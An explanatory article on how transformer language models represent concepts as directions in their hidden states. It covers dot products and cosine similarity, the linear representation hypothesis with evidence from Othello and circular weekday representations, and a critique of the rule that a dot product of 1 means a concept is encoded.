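# Concepts as directions in transformer embedding spaces, and what a dot product of 1 shows

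## Hidden states, directions and dot products in a transformer

A large language model predicts how text continues. Almost all such models are transformers, neural networks that turn each fragment of the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then revise that vector in many steps until the model can compute a prediction from it. Training determines these numbers without anyone assigning them meanings in advance, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what they stand for.

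Much of that research treats a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. A concept here is any property of the input or output that a vector may carry, such as "French" or "first name Michael". Many researchers use the word "feature" instead, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. A direction is a vector considered without its length. To check for a concept, researchers take the dot product of the model's vector with the concept's direction. Sanderson and Sun (2024) give the simplest version in *How might LLMs store facts*, a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, where a dot product of 1 with the "Michael" direction means that the vector encodes the first name Michael. Judging that statement requires knowing which vector it concerns and what a dot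 product measures.

### One token's path through the model

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) splits "cleverest" into "cle", "ve" and "rest". OpenAI's GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each with its own identification number. The model uses this number only to look up the token embedding, a fixed vector, before any layer runs. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) points out that token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. In GPT-3 each token embedding has 12,288 numbers, so the table of all the embeddings holds about 618 million.

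The token "bank" starts from the same token embedding in "the central bank" and "the river bank", because the embedding lookup depends only on the token, not on the neighbouring words. Some models also add a vector for the token's position at this point, while others introduce position later. Any difference between the hidden states of the two "bank" tokens has to come from the layers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes a weighted sum over the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and in this way brings information from "central" to the position of "bank". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update with the same number of coordinates and adds it on, so the vector at any point is a running total:

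final hidden state = token embedding + all attention updates + all MLP updates

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. A hidden state is the value of the total for one token at one layer. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Its final hidden state at each position is the sum of 65 vectors: one token embedding and 64 updates, two from each layer.

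Because layers add to the hidden state, whatever a layer writes stays in the total unless a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do this. The hidden state at "bank" may therefore still contain the original token embedding, along with information about "central" and about what the model will predict. The mixture changes with depth. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, observe that the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the last ones, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

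Suppose a toy model has three dimensions and one layer, and its token embedding of "bank" is (1, 0, 1). Attention to the token "central" adds (1, −1, 0), and the MLP adds (0, 2, 1). The final hidden state is the sum of these three vectors, (2, 1, 2).

To turn this into a prediction, the model stores one more vector for every token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector. It takes the dot product of the final hidden state with each of them: multiply the matching coordinates and add the results. The number that comes out is the token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of three possible continuations, the toy model gives:

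| Next token | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "raised" | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.67 |
| "said" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 |
| "flooded" | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 0.09 |

The token "said" has a dot product of exactly 1 here, but that value has no significance on its own. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three would not change any probability.

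Many models save memory by using the same vector as a token's embedding and its unembedding vector, which Jurafsky and Martin call weight tying. Other models learn two separate vectors. The name "unembedding" can mislead, since the operation does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a transformer with no layers, which predicts best if it gives "Obama" a high score after "Barack", whereas a true inverse would return "Barack".

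Real models also use layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before each part of a layer uses it and again before the unembedding. The toy model leaves this out.

### Three things that go by the name "embedding"

The literature uses "embedding" for at least three kinds of vector, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another. In the lessons by Sanderson and Sun, the word covers both the token embedding and every vector it becomes as it passes through the layers. Jurafsky and Martin separate static embeddings, which are the same in every sentence, from contextual embeddings, which are hidden states. Engineers who build search systems use the word for the output of a text-embedding model, which is a single vector for a whole passage. AI Engineer's *Embeddings and Representation Learning* extends the word to vectors for images, users and products.

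Elhage and colleagues avoided calling hidden states "embeddings" because the word suggests that the vector at "bank" is about "bank", when much of it may concern other tokens. In what follows, "token embedding" means only the looked-up vector, "hidden state" means the vector for one token at one layer, and a vector for a whole text is the output of a text-embedding model. The "Michael" claim must be about hidden states, because "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens, and the vector at "Jordan" can include the first name only after attention has brought it there.

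### Dot product, length, projection and cosine

Take the toy hidden state **h** = (2, 1, 2) and a second vector **v** = (0, 3, 4), which could be a candidate for some concept's direction. By coordinates, their dot product is

**h** · **v** = (2 × 0) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 11

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, which is Pythagoras' theorem in three dimensions. For **h** that is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and for **v** it is √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5. The same dot product also has a geometric form:

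**h** · **v** = (length of **h**) × (length of **v**) × (cosine of the angle between them)

Since 11 = 3 × 5 × cosine, the cosine is 11/15, or about 0.73, and the angle is about 43 degrees. This cosine is called the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and it equals their dot product after each has been scaled to length 1. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and it is 0 for perpendicular vectors.

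Projecting **h** onto **v** removes the length of **v** but keeps the length of **h**, whereas the dot product keeps both lengths and the cosine removes both. Dividing **v** by its length gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The dot product of **h** with this vector is 2.2, which is how far **h** extends in the direction of **v**. The result would be negative if **h** extended in the opposite direction.

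The three measures respond differently when one of the vectors doubles:

| | **h** and **v** | 2**h** and **v** | **h** and 2**v** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| Projection onto the direction of **v** | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Doubling either vector doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine unchanged, which matters when comparing dot products across vectors of different lengths. The University of Oxford's *Transformers* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the usual rule of thumb that a large dot product means similar meaning, but Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, warns that length biases the result. The bias is large in an example from Jurafsky and Martin, who describe words by how often other words occur near them in Wikipedia. Near "digital", the word "data" occurs 1,683 times and "computer" 1,670 times; near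 "information", the counts are 3,982 and 3,325. Using only those two counts, the dot product of "digital" with "information" is about 12.3 million, more than twice the dot product of "digital" with itself, which is about 5.6 million. The cosines are 0.996 and 1, which correctly rank "digital" as more similar to itself than to "information".

Cosine is not necessarily the better tool for finding a concept, because it also depends on unrelated parts of the hidden state. If the first coordinate of **h** changes from 2 to 50, the dot product with **v** is still 11, because **v** has a zero in that place. The cosine falls from 0.73 to 0.04, because the hidden state is now much longer and mostly perpendicular to **v**. If **v** did stand for a concept, and the model had only added a lot of unrelated information, the dot product would not change, but the concept would seem to have almost vanished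 if judged by the cosine.

Interpretability research also relies heavily on the fact that the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The toy hidden state is the sum of three contributions, whose dot products with **v** are 4 for the token embedding, −3 for the attention update and 10 for the MLP update. These again add up to 11. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show how the same arithmetic splits a token's score into the parts that each component of the model contributed directly. The same total of 11 could also come from several small contributions, or from a large one that another partly cancels.

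### Dot products inside the layers

Transformers take dot products of this kind themselves. An MLP first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, which means taking the dot product of the hidden state with each row. GPT-3 has 49,152 such rows in every layer, four for each dimension of the hidden state. The MLP then adds a fixed number, the bias, to each result (some recent models omit this) and replaces negative values with zero, though many models use a smoother version of this cut-off. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. A second matrix holds one output vector for each neuron. The MLP multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds the sum to the residual stream, in some models with a further bias. In the toy model, suppose one row is (1, −1, 0), with a bias of −2 and an output vector of (0, 2, 1). After attention has brought in "central", the hidden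 state is (2, −1, 1), so the dot product is 3, the neuron's activation is 1, and the MLP adds (0, 2, 1). For the bare token embedding (1, 0, 1), the dot product is 1. Adding the bias gives −1, which the cut-off replaces with 0, so the MLP adds nothing.

Here the bias sets the threshold at 2, so a dot product of 1 is too low and a dot product of 3 is high enough. A researcher who computes a dot product outside the model has no such threshold. Sanderson and Sun describe a small experiment of this sort with simple word vectors, in which they subtracted the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats" to get a possible plural direction, then took its dot product with various nouns. Plural nouns gave consistently higher values than singular ones, and the words "one", "two", "three" and "four" gave increasing values. One would expect this pattern under the linear representation hypothesis, the family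 of claims that models represent concepts as directions. In the version that *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tests, a hidden state's projection onto a concept's direction should rise or fall steadily with the presence of that concept.

Ordering words by their dot products does not set a value at which a word counts as plural. The size of a dot product cannot settle this without a rule for the length of **v**, because dividing **v** by 11 reduces its dot product with **h** from 11 to 1 without changing the hidden state or the direction. Svozil adds that a property may be readable along a direction that the model does not use.

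## Why concepts are modelled as directions, and which ones are not

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues worked with a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model that reads a text one token at a time and carries a single running vector forward. The network's word vectors roughly obeyed equations such as

"king" − "queen" ≈ "man" − "woman"

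If one vector leads from male words to their female counterparts, adding it to "king" should give a vector near "queen". Analogies like this often work, though less reliably than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

### Three claims under one name

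Researchers now use "linear representation hypothesis" for this pattern and for two related claims, which demand different things of a model.

The constant-offset claim is the one behind the analogies: changing one concept while everything else stays the same always moves the vector in the same direction. The sum claim goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, paraphrase it as

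**h** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + f₃**v**₃ + …

Here each **v** is the feature vector of one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. For any given input, most of the f values are zero. The feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, which leaves room for more concepts than dimensions. The readability claim requires only that **w** · **h** + b recovers the concept's value for some readout vector **w** and some constant b.

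The sum claim implies constant offsets. If "king" and "queen" differ only in the term for gender, every other term cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. It also makes concepts readable, as long as the feature vectors do not overlap too much. The implication does not run the other way. Suppose a model stores four words in two dimensions:

| | Male | Female | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
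| Royal | "king" (1, 0) | "queen" (−1, 5) | (2, −5) |
| Common | "man" (1, 3) | "woman" (−1, 3) | (2, 0) |

The readout vector (1, 0) separates male from female words without error, but the two offsets point in quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.37. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses this cosine as its measure of linearity. A perfect probe therefore supports the claim of readability but leaves the other two claims open.

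The sum claim also has a problem with order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of a network that has to remember the sequence 2, 1, 7. If its hidden state is the sum of a vector for each number, then 2, 7, 1 gives the same hidden state. Treating "7 in third place" as a concept of its own would avoid this, but language would then need a separate concept for every word in every grammatical slot. Zhang and McCoy instead give each word one vector and each slot another, multiply every coordinate of the first by every coordinate of the second, and add up the results for all the words. On sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", a fitted version explained more than 60% of the variance in three large language models' hidden states at the full stop, and more than 90% for three text-embedding models. This refines the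 sum claim more than it contradicts it, because the result is still a sum and a linear readout can still recover who saw whom.

### How much the hypothesis claims

The survey traces the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper about people placing numbers along an imaginary line, and finds only two more uses before 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. Google Scholar shows 11 new papers with the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A large share of them assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools, without testing it.

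Researchers differ in what they assume. In 2024 Smith distinguished a strong form, in which models represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent only some that way. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and several now exist. The weak form is hard to refute, because its defender can answer that any concept without a direction was not one of the "some". Evidence for one concept also does not carry over to the next, and new models keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested. Read literally, the weak form is true but uninformative, because a single confirmed example is enough to establish it.

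The survey limits each claim to a particular model, layer, concept and set of inputs. The concept is linearly represented there if, for some matrix W and constant vector **b**, the average error of W**h** + **b** stays within a stated tolerance. Meeting this definition doesn't show that the model uses the information W can extract. The definition is designed so that a concept can fail it. The result may depend on how the concept is defined, since "gender" defined by pairs such as "king" and "queen" may behave differently from "gender" defined by sentences about nurses. It also depends on the tolerance, since a probe with 75% accuracy passes only under a lenient one.

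### Reading a concept in one step

The simplest explanation for why a model would store concepts as directions is that every MLP begins with dot products. If a concept lies along a direction, a neuron can respond to it after that single step, and each neuron can pick out a different combination of concepts. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) offers this as a possible reason and leaves a full explanation to others. The survey calls a similar proposal, that networks favour information they can retrieve with little computation, largely speculative.

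Their own experiment is the best test of it, and began with an apparent counterexample. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles and flip the opposing discs they enclose. The model received only lists of moves, not the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then tried to recover the state of each tile from the hidden states. A linear probe, which is a set of readout vectors fitted to labelled examples, got more than 20% of the tiles wrong at every layer. A non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, brought the error below 2%. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

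Nanda and colleagues kept the model and changed the question. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the percentages of tiles that each probe classified correctly, at four of the eight points in the model where they measured:

| Probe | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
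| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The colour probe had to fail if the hidden state stores whose disc it is and whose turn it is along two directions. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear readout of the colour has the form am + bt + c. Its values add up to 2c over the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also over the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no threshold can have both black cases above it and both white cases below. The ceiling of 75% fits this account, because about 53% of tiles are empty, and a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

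*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, a rise from 90.8% to 99.5%. It points out that "mine" and "yours" are the natural categories because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the current player's and which are the opponent's. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned similar board features. This strengthens the case that such models represent a board, though it is weaker evidence that the representation is linear.

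The Othello result supports the one-step explanation because the model's directions match the distinctions that its next computation needs. It does not show that layers can use only directions. The non-linear probe that read off black and white has the same structure as an MLP, so a later layer could in principle have read them off too. A direction saves the later layer this extra computation, and training may favour directions for that reason.

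If every failed probe can be explained by saying that the researcher chose the wrong concept, no failure counts against the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They imagine finding a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two bodies, and ask whether it is a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. In the Othello case, the new categories had to pass a separate test. Adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states changed the model's moves to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change.

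### What training favours

A second explanation is based on how models learn. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, training to predict the next token pushes unembedding vectors towards constant offsets. The proof assumes that every token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and that a context settles some of these and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open.

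Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities. With **h** for the final hidden state and **u** for an unembedding vector,

ln (probability of "king" / probability of "queen") = **h** · (**u**ₖᵢₙ𝓰 − **u**_queen)

Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the ratio of the male word's probability to the female word's is the same for every pair of words. Then the differences "king" − "queen" and "man" − "woman" have equal dot products with every hidden state from these contexts. The two differences are therefore equal along every direction these hidden states span, which is the constant-offset claim. This strong assumption holds if concepts occur independently of each other, which they seldom do in real text.

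The second half of the argument doesn't need it, and looks at contexts that settle the gender. After "She ruled as", the probability of "king" should be close to zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of "king" and "queen". For every such pair of words, the difference vector has to separate the hidden states of male contexts from those of female ones. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, is known to converge to the direction that separates two such groups by the widest margin. That direction depends on the hidden states and not on the words, so the difference vectors of all the pairs turn towards it. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between these vectors approaches 1.

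It approaches 1 in the limit of endless training, with the hidden states held fixed and a simplified loss. Yang and colleagues work out what happens under other conditions. Their data consist of red and blue squares and circles, and they ask whether the offset from circle to square is the same for red shapes as for blue ones. For a two-layer network without non-linear steps, the cosine after training is

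(1 − √(pq)) / (1 + √(pq))

where p describes the inputs and q the targets. Each is the strength of the variation that belongs to particular combinations of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the variation due to shape alone. If either is zero, the offsets become parallel. If both are 0.5, the cosine stops at 0.33. A deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained also levelled off well below 1, after rising and falling on the way. Training does push towards linear structure, on this evidence, but how far it gets depends on the data.

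Language models show a similar dependence. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as country and capital, or musician and instrument. For each relation they fitted one linear map, W**s** + **b**, from a middle-layer hidden state **s** for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the final hidden state that produces the object ("trumpet"). They measured how often they could use the map to change the model's answer to another object from the same relation, such as "guitar". This success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text, and a weaker correlation with the frequency of either one alone.

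There also seems to be a threshold above which the linear map works reliably. Its success rate was consistently above 90% once subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B, whether the model reached that count early or late in training. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given examples, but the linear map succeeded in only 44% of cases, so the model must retrieve these facts some other way.

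Merullo and colleagues observed existing models and did not train new ones on altered text, so frequency may be a proxy for some other cause. They also use "linear" in a wider sense, to describe a whole matrix that maps one hidden state to another. Such a matrix can exist without any single direction that represents "capital city".

### Clearest in the middle, explained at the end

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues concern the final hidden state, because the model multiplies only that state by unembedding vectors. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. According to the survey, probes for sentiment do best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Readouts of places and dates stop improving about halfway through the model. In a 28-layer model, probes for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The non-linear representations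 that researchers did find were most often in the last layer, where the theory suggests they should be linear.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence for the middle layers. It covers chains of increasingly broad categories, such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia. Linear readouts from the hidden state of the smaller category identified the next larger one with an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.84 across four models, compared with less than 0.02 when the labels were shuffled. The extracted directions did not always have much influence on the output. For organisms, the readouts had an accuracy of 0.80 in Qwen3 14B, but pushing the model's hidden states along those directions changed the answer in only 12% of cases.

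There is no settled explanation for why directions fit concepts best in the middle layers, and the survey lists the question as an open problem. The one-step argument covers these layers better than the softmax argument does, because it applies wherever another layer takes the hidden state as input. The last hidden state is used only to rank the possible next tokens, so a concept such as sentiment may survive there only through its effect on that ranking. This is plausible, but no experiment has isolated it. Yang and colleagues find that offsets become more parallel with depth and that non-linear steps weaken this parallelism again. That could explain the improvement through the early layers, but hardly the decline after the middle.

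### Days on a circle

Some concepts do not fit even a well-chosen direction. Engels and colleagues searched for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. They grouped similar vectors and examined the shapes each group traced out. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order on a circle.

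Not every flat cluster of points needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. First names look more like breeds of dog, which makes a "Michael" direction more plausible. The days of the week, which lie on a circle, do not split in either way.

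The models also use the circle. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues replaced the position of "Monday" on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state.

To see what a circle does to a dot product, place the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Counting Monday as day 0, day k sits at

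(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The reading along the Monday direction is the dot product with (1, 0), which is the first coordinate. The second column gives the reading along the perpendicular direction, (0, 1).

| Day | Monday direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
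| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the reading along the Monday direction would be 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day. On the circle, the reading depends on how far a day is from Monday in the week. Tuesday's reading of 0.62 does not mean that it is 62% Monday, and Thursday's lower reading does not make it more absent than Wednesday. A threshold between 0.62 and 1 would still pick out Monday correctly if the radius stayed the same. In GPT-2 the radius varies along a further "intensity" direction, so the points form something closer to a cone. At a radius of 1.6, Tuesday's reading along the Monday direction is 1.00, the same as Monday's at a radius of 1.

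Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that the circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace. Two dot products, one per column of the table, identify every day. The sum also still holds if a term such as f₁**v**₁ can be a point in a small subspace instead of a number times one vector. Engels and colleagues agree, and say that by "non-linear" they mean only that one dimension is not enough. Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 paper, has argued that the claim about directions matters more than the claim that each concept needs just one.

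However, "one day later" is a rotation by about 51 degrees, so it has no constant offset. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). The 2013 claim that started this discussion, that a relation corresponds to a constant offset, therefore fails for "one day later".

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little evidence in Llama 3.1 8B that points between two days on the circle represent times between them, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues had seen hints of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" shifted the point towards Tuesday. In Llama, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by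 less than 0.02 hours. The time of day has its own direction outside the plane of the circle, and an equally large push along it changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Prompts that expressed doubt between two days did not fill the gaps between the days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the points stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards as the uncertainty increased. A lower reading along the Monday direction may therefore come from a neighbouring day or from uncertainty about Monday. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays have only seven values, however, and the team leaves continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

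### Spirals, magnitudes and tangents

In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral, which combines a line with circles. Position along the spiral's axis increases with the number, as the linear hypothesis predicts. Positions around the axis repeat, so 7 and 17 share a point on a circle with a period of ten. In *LLMs think in circles*, the mathematician David Bachman compares addition to moving the hands of several clocks. He also describes work by the company Goodfire in which Llama 3.1 used the same neurons for addition and for finding the month sixteen months after August. Gupta and colleagues warn, based on related research, that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle and still compute the answer by other means.

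All these shapes fit into a few linear dimensions, unlike a representation found in small recurrent networks. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest ones, with 48 and 64 dimensions, stored each token's position by scale, much as a decimal number stores the digits 2, 1, 7 as 2 + 0.1 + 0.07 = 2.17. This preserves the order, but all three digits lie along one direction, so a dot product can only multiply 2.17 as a whole. Reading the second digit requires working out the first and subtracting it. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because reading them means peeling off one layer at a time.

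They tested this by swapping single tokens inside the hidden state. In the two smallest networks, swaps that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while swaps that assumed different scales worked 83% and 87% of the time. In the network with 1,024 dimensions, the linear swaps always worked. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore false for neural networks in general. The implications for large transformers are less clear, because these networks had a different architecture and used scale when they had too few dimensions, and even the large ones were compatible with the onion scheme.

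*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell straight parts from curved ones in hidden states that mix them. It treats all the hidden states that actually occur in a layer as a surface. The tangent space at a point consists of the directions in which one can move a short way and stay on the surface. If a hidden state contains a concept as a multiple of one vector, a slightly stronger or weaker version of the concept is also a possible hidden state, so the vector lies in the tangent space. On a circle, the vector from the centre to a point is perpendicular to the tangent there. At Monday's point, (1, 0), the circle runs in the direction (0, 1), and the dot product of the two is 0. Projecting a hidden state onto its tangent space should therefore keep the concepts that behave like directions and remove the circles.

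Mackey and colleagues separated the two kinds of representation in a small network with 16 dimensions. They had trained it on two tasks at once: adding numbers on a clock with 53 hours, which it represented with circles, and reproducing a short list of values, which it represented with directions. Keeping only the tangent part of the hidden state left the list task almost intact and reduced the addition to chance. Keeping only the rest had the reverse effect. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of what they could interpret lay in the tangent part, except on tasks with a known curved geometry. The separation is approximate in these models because curves other than perfect circles around the origin leave traces in the tangent part, and because the surface itself has to be estimated.

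## The claim that a dot product of 1 means a concept is encoded

A single direction is plausible for a first name, though not for the days of the week. Sanderson and Sun assume one direction for the first name Michael, another for the last name Jordan and a third for basketball, all nearly perpendicular to one another. Under their rule, a vector from inside the model encodes the idea of a person with the first name Michael if its dot product with the Michael direction is 1, and does not if the dot product is zero or negative. They do not discuss values between 0 and 1, and they set aside "the very reasonable question" of what a value above 1 might mean.

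The rule is part of an explanation of how an MLP could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Changing the numbers in that explanation shows how much it depends on the value 1.

### A neuron for one full name

Let **M** and **J** be the Michael and Jordan directions, each of length 1 and exactly perpendicular, so that **M** · **J** = 0. Attention has already brought the first name to the token "Jordan", where the hidden state is **E** = **M** + **J**. Its reading along the Michael direction is

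**M** · **E** = **M** · **M** + **M** · **J** = 1 + 0 = 1

and its reading along the Jordan direction is 1 for the same reason. Now suppose that one row of the MLP's first matrix is **M** + **J**, with a bias of −1. The neuron adds the two readings, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0.

| Name | Michael reading | Jordan reading | Sum minus 1 | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
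| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is active only when both names are present, so it acts as an AND gate. If its output vector is the basketball direction, the MLP adds that direction to the hidden state for Michael Jordan and adds nothing for the other three. Sanderson and Sun note that the same output vector could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

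The bias has to suit the size of the readings. With readings of 0 and 1, any bias from −1 down to just above −2 would separate Michael Jordan from the others. A bias of −1 conveniently produces an activation of exactly 1, but it leaves no margin because Michael Phelps is right on the threshold.

### Four changes to the example

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the Michael Jordan case.

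| Change | Michael reading | Jordan reading | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names 10 times larger, row 10 times smaller | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Hidden state scaled to length 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Hidden state is 2**M**, with no Jordan | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **M** · **J** is 0.1 instead of 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

**Scale.** Suppose training had made the name components of every hidden state *c* times larger, and every row that reads them *c* times smaller. The neuron would then compute

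(**M** + **J**)/*c* · *c*(**M** + **J**) − 1 = 2 − 1 = 1

as before, but the reading along the Michael direction would be *c*. The network gives the same output for every input, so its behaviour cannot reveal whether "Michael" has a reading of 1, 10 or 0.1. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the general form of this change, in which one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate.

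The neuron's own activation of 1 is just as arbitrary. *Flat oceans* (2026) rescales it by multiplying the row and the bias by a positive number *c*, which multiplies the activation by *c*, and then dividing the output vector by *c*. In its tests, this left the outputs unchanged for networks with a hard cut-off at zero, but not for networks with GELU, a common smoother version. With GELU, the scale of the name components can still be chosen freely, because it cancels before GELU is applied.

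The example leaves out layer normalisation, which would prevent this exact cancellation because enlarging only the names would also change the length by which the model divides. But if the token embedding and all the updates grow by the same factor, normalisation removes that factor before any layer reads the hidden state, while a reading from the raw hidden state still grows by that factor.

The vector **M** + **J** has length √2. Scaling it to length 1 reduces its dot products with **M** and **J** from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. If a concept is encoded only when its dot product is 1, the scaled vector encodes neither name. The neuron still responds, with an activation of 2/√2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, and the MLP adds a weaker basketball component.

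With more concepts in the hidden state, the same scaling can switch the neuron off. Adding two more concepts of length 1, perpendicular to the names and to each other, increases the total length to 2. After scaling, each name has a reading of 0.5, and the neuron's activation is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Both names are still present in the same proportion to each other, but the unrelated concepts have lowered their combined reading to the threshold.

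**More than 1.** A hidden state of 2**M** contains no last name at all, yet the neuron responds exactly as it does to Michael Jordan, because it receives only the sum of the two readings. The lesson avoids this by ignoring values above 1. That omission is necessary for the AND gate to work, and no other choice of weights would make it unnecessary. Let a neuron multiply the Michael reading by *p* and the Jordan reading by *q*, then add a bias *b*. To respond to the full name but not to Jordan alone, it needs

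*p* + *q* + *b* > 0 and *q* + *b* ≤ 0

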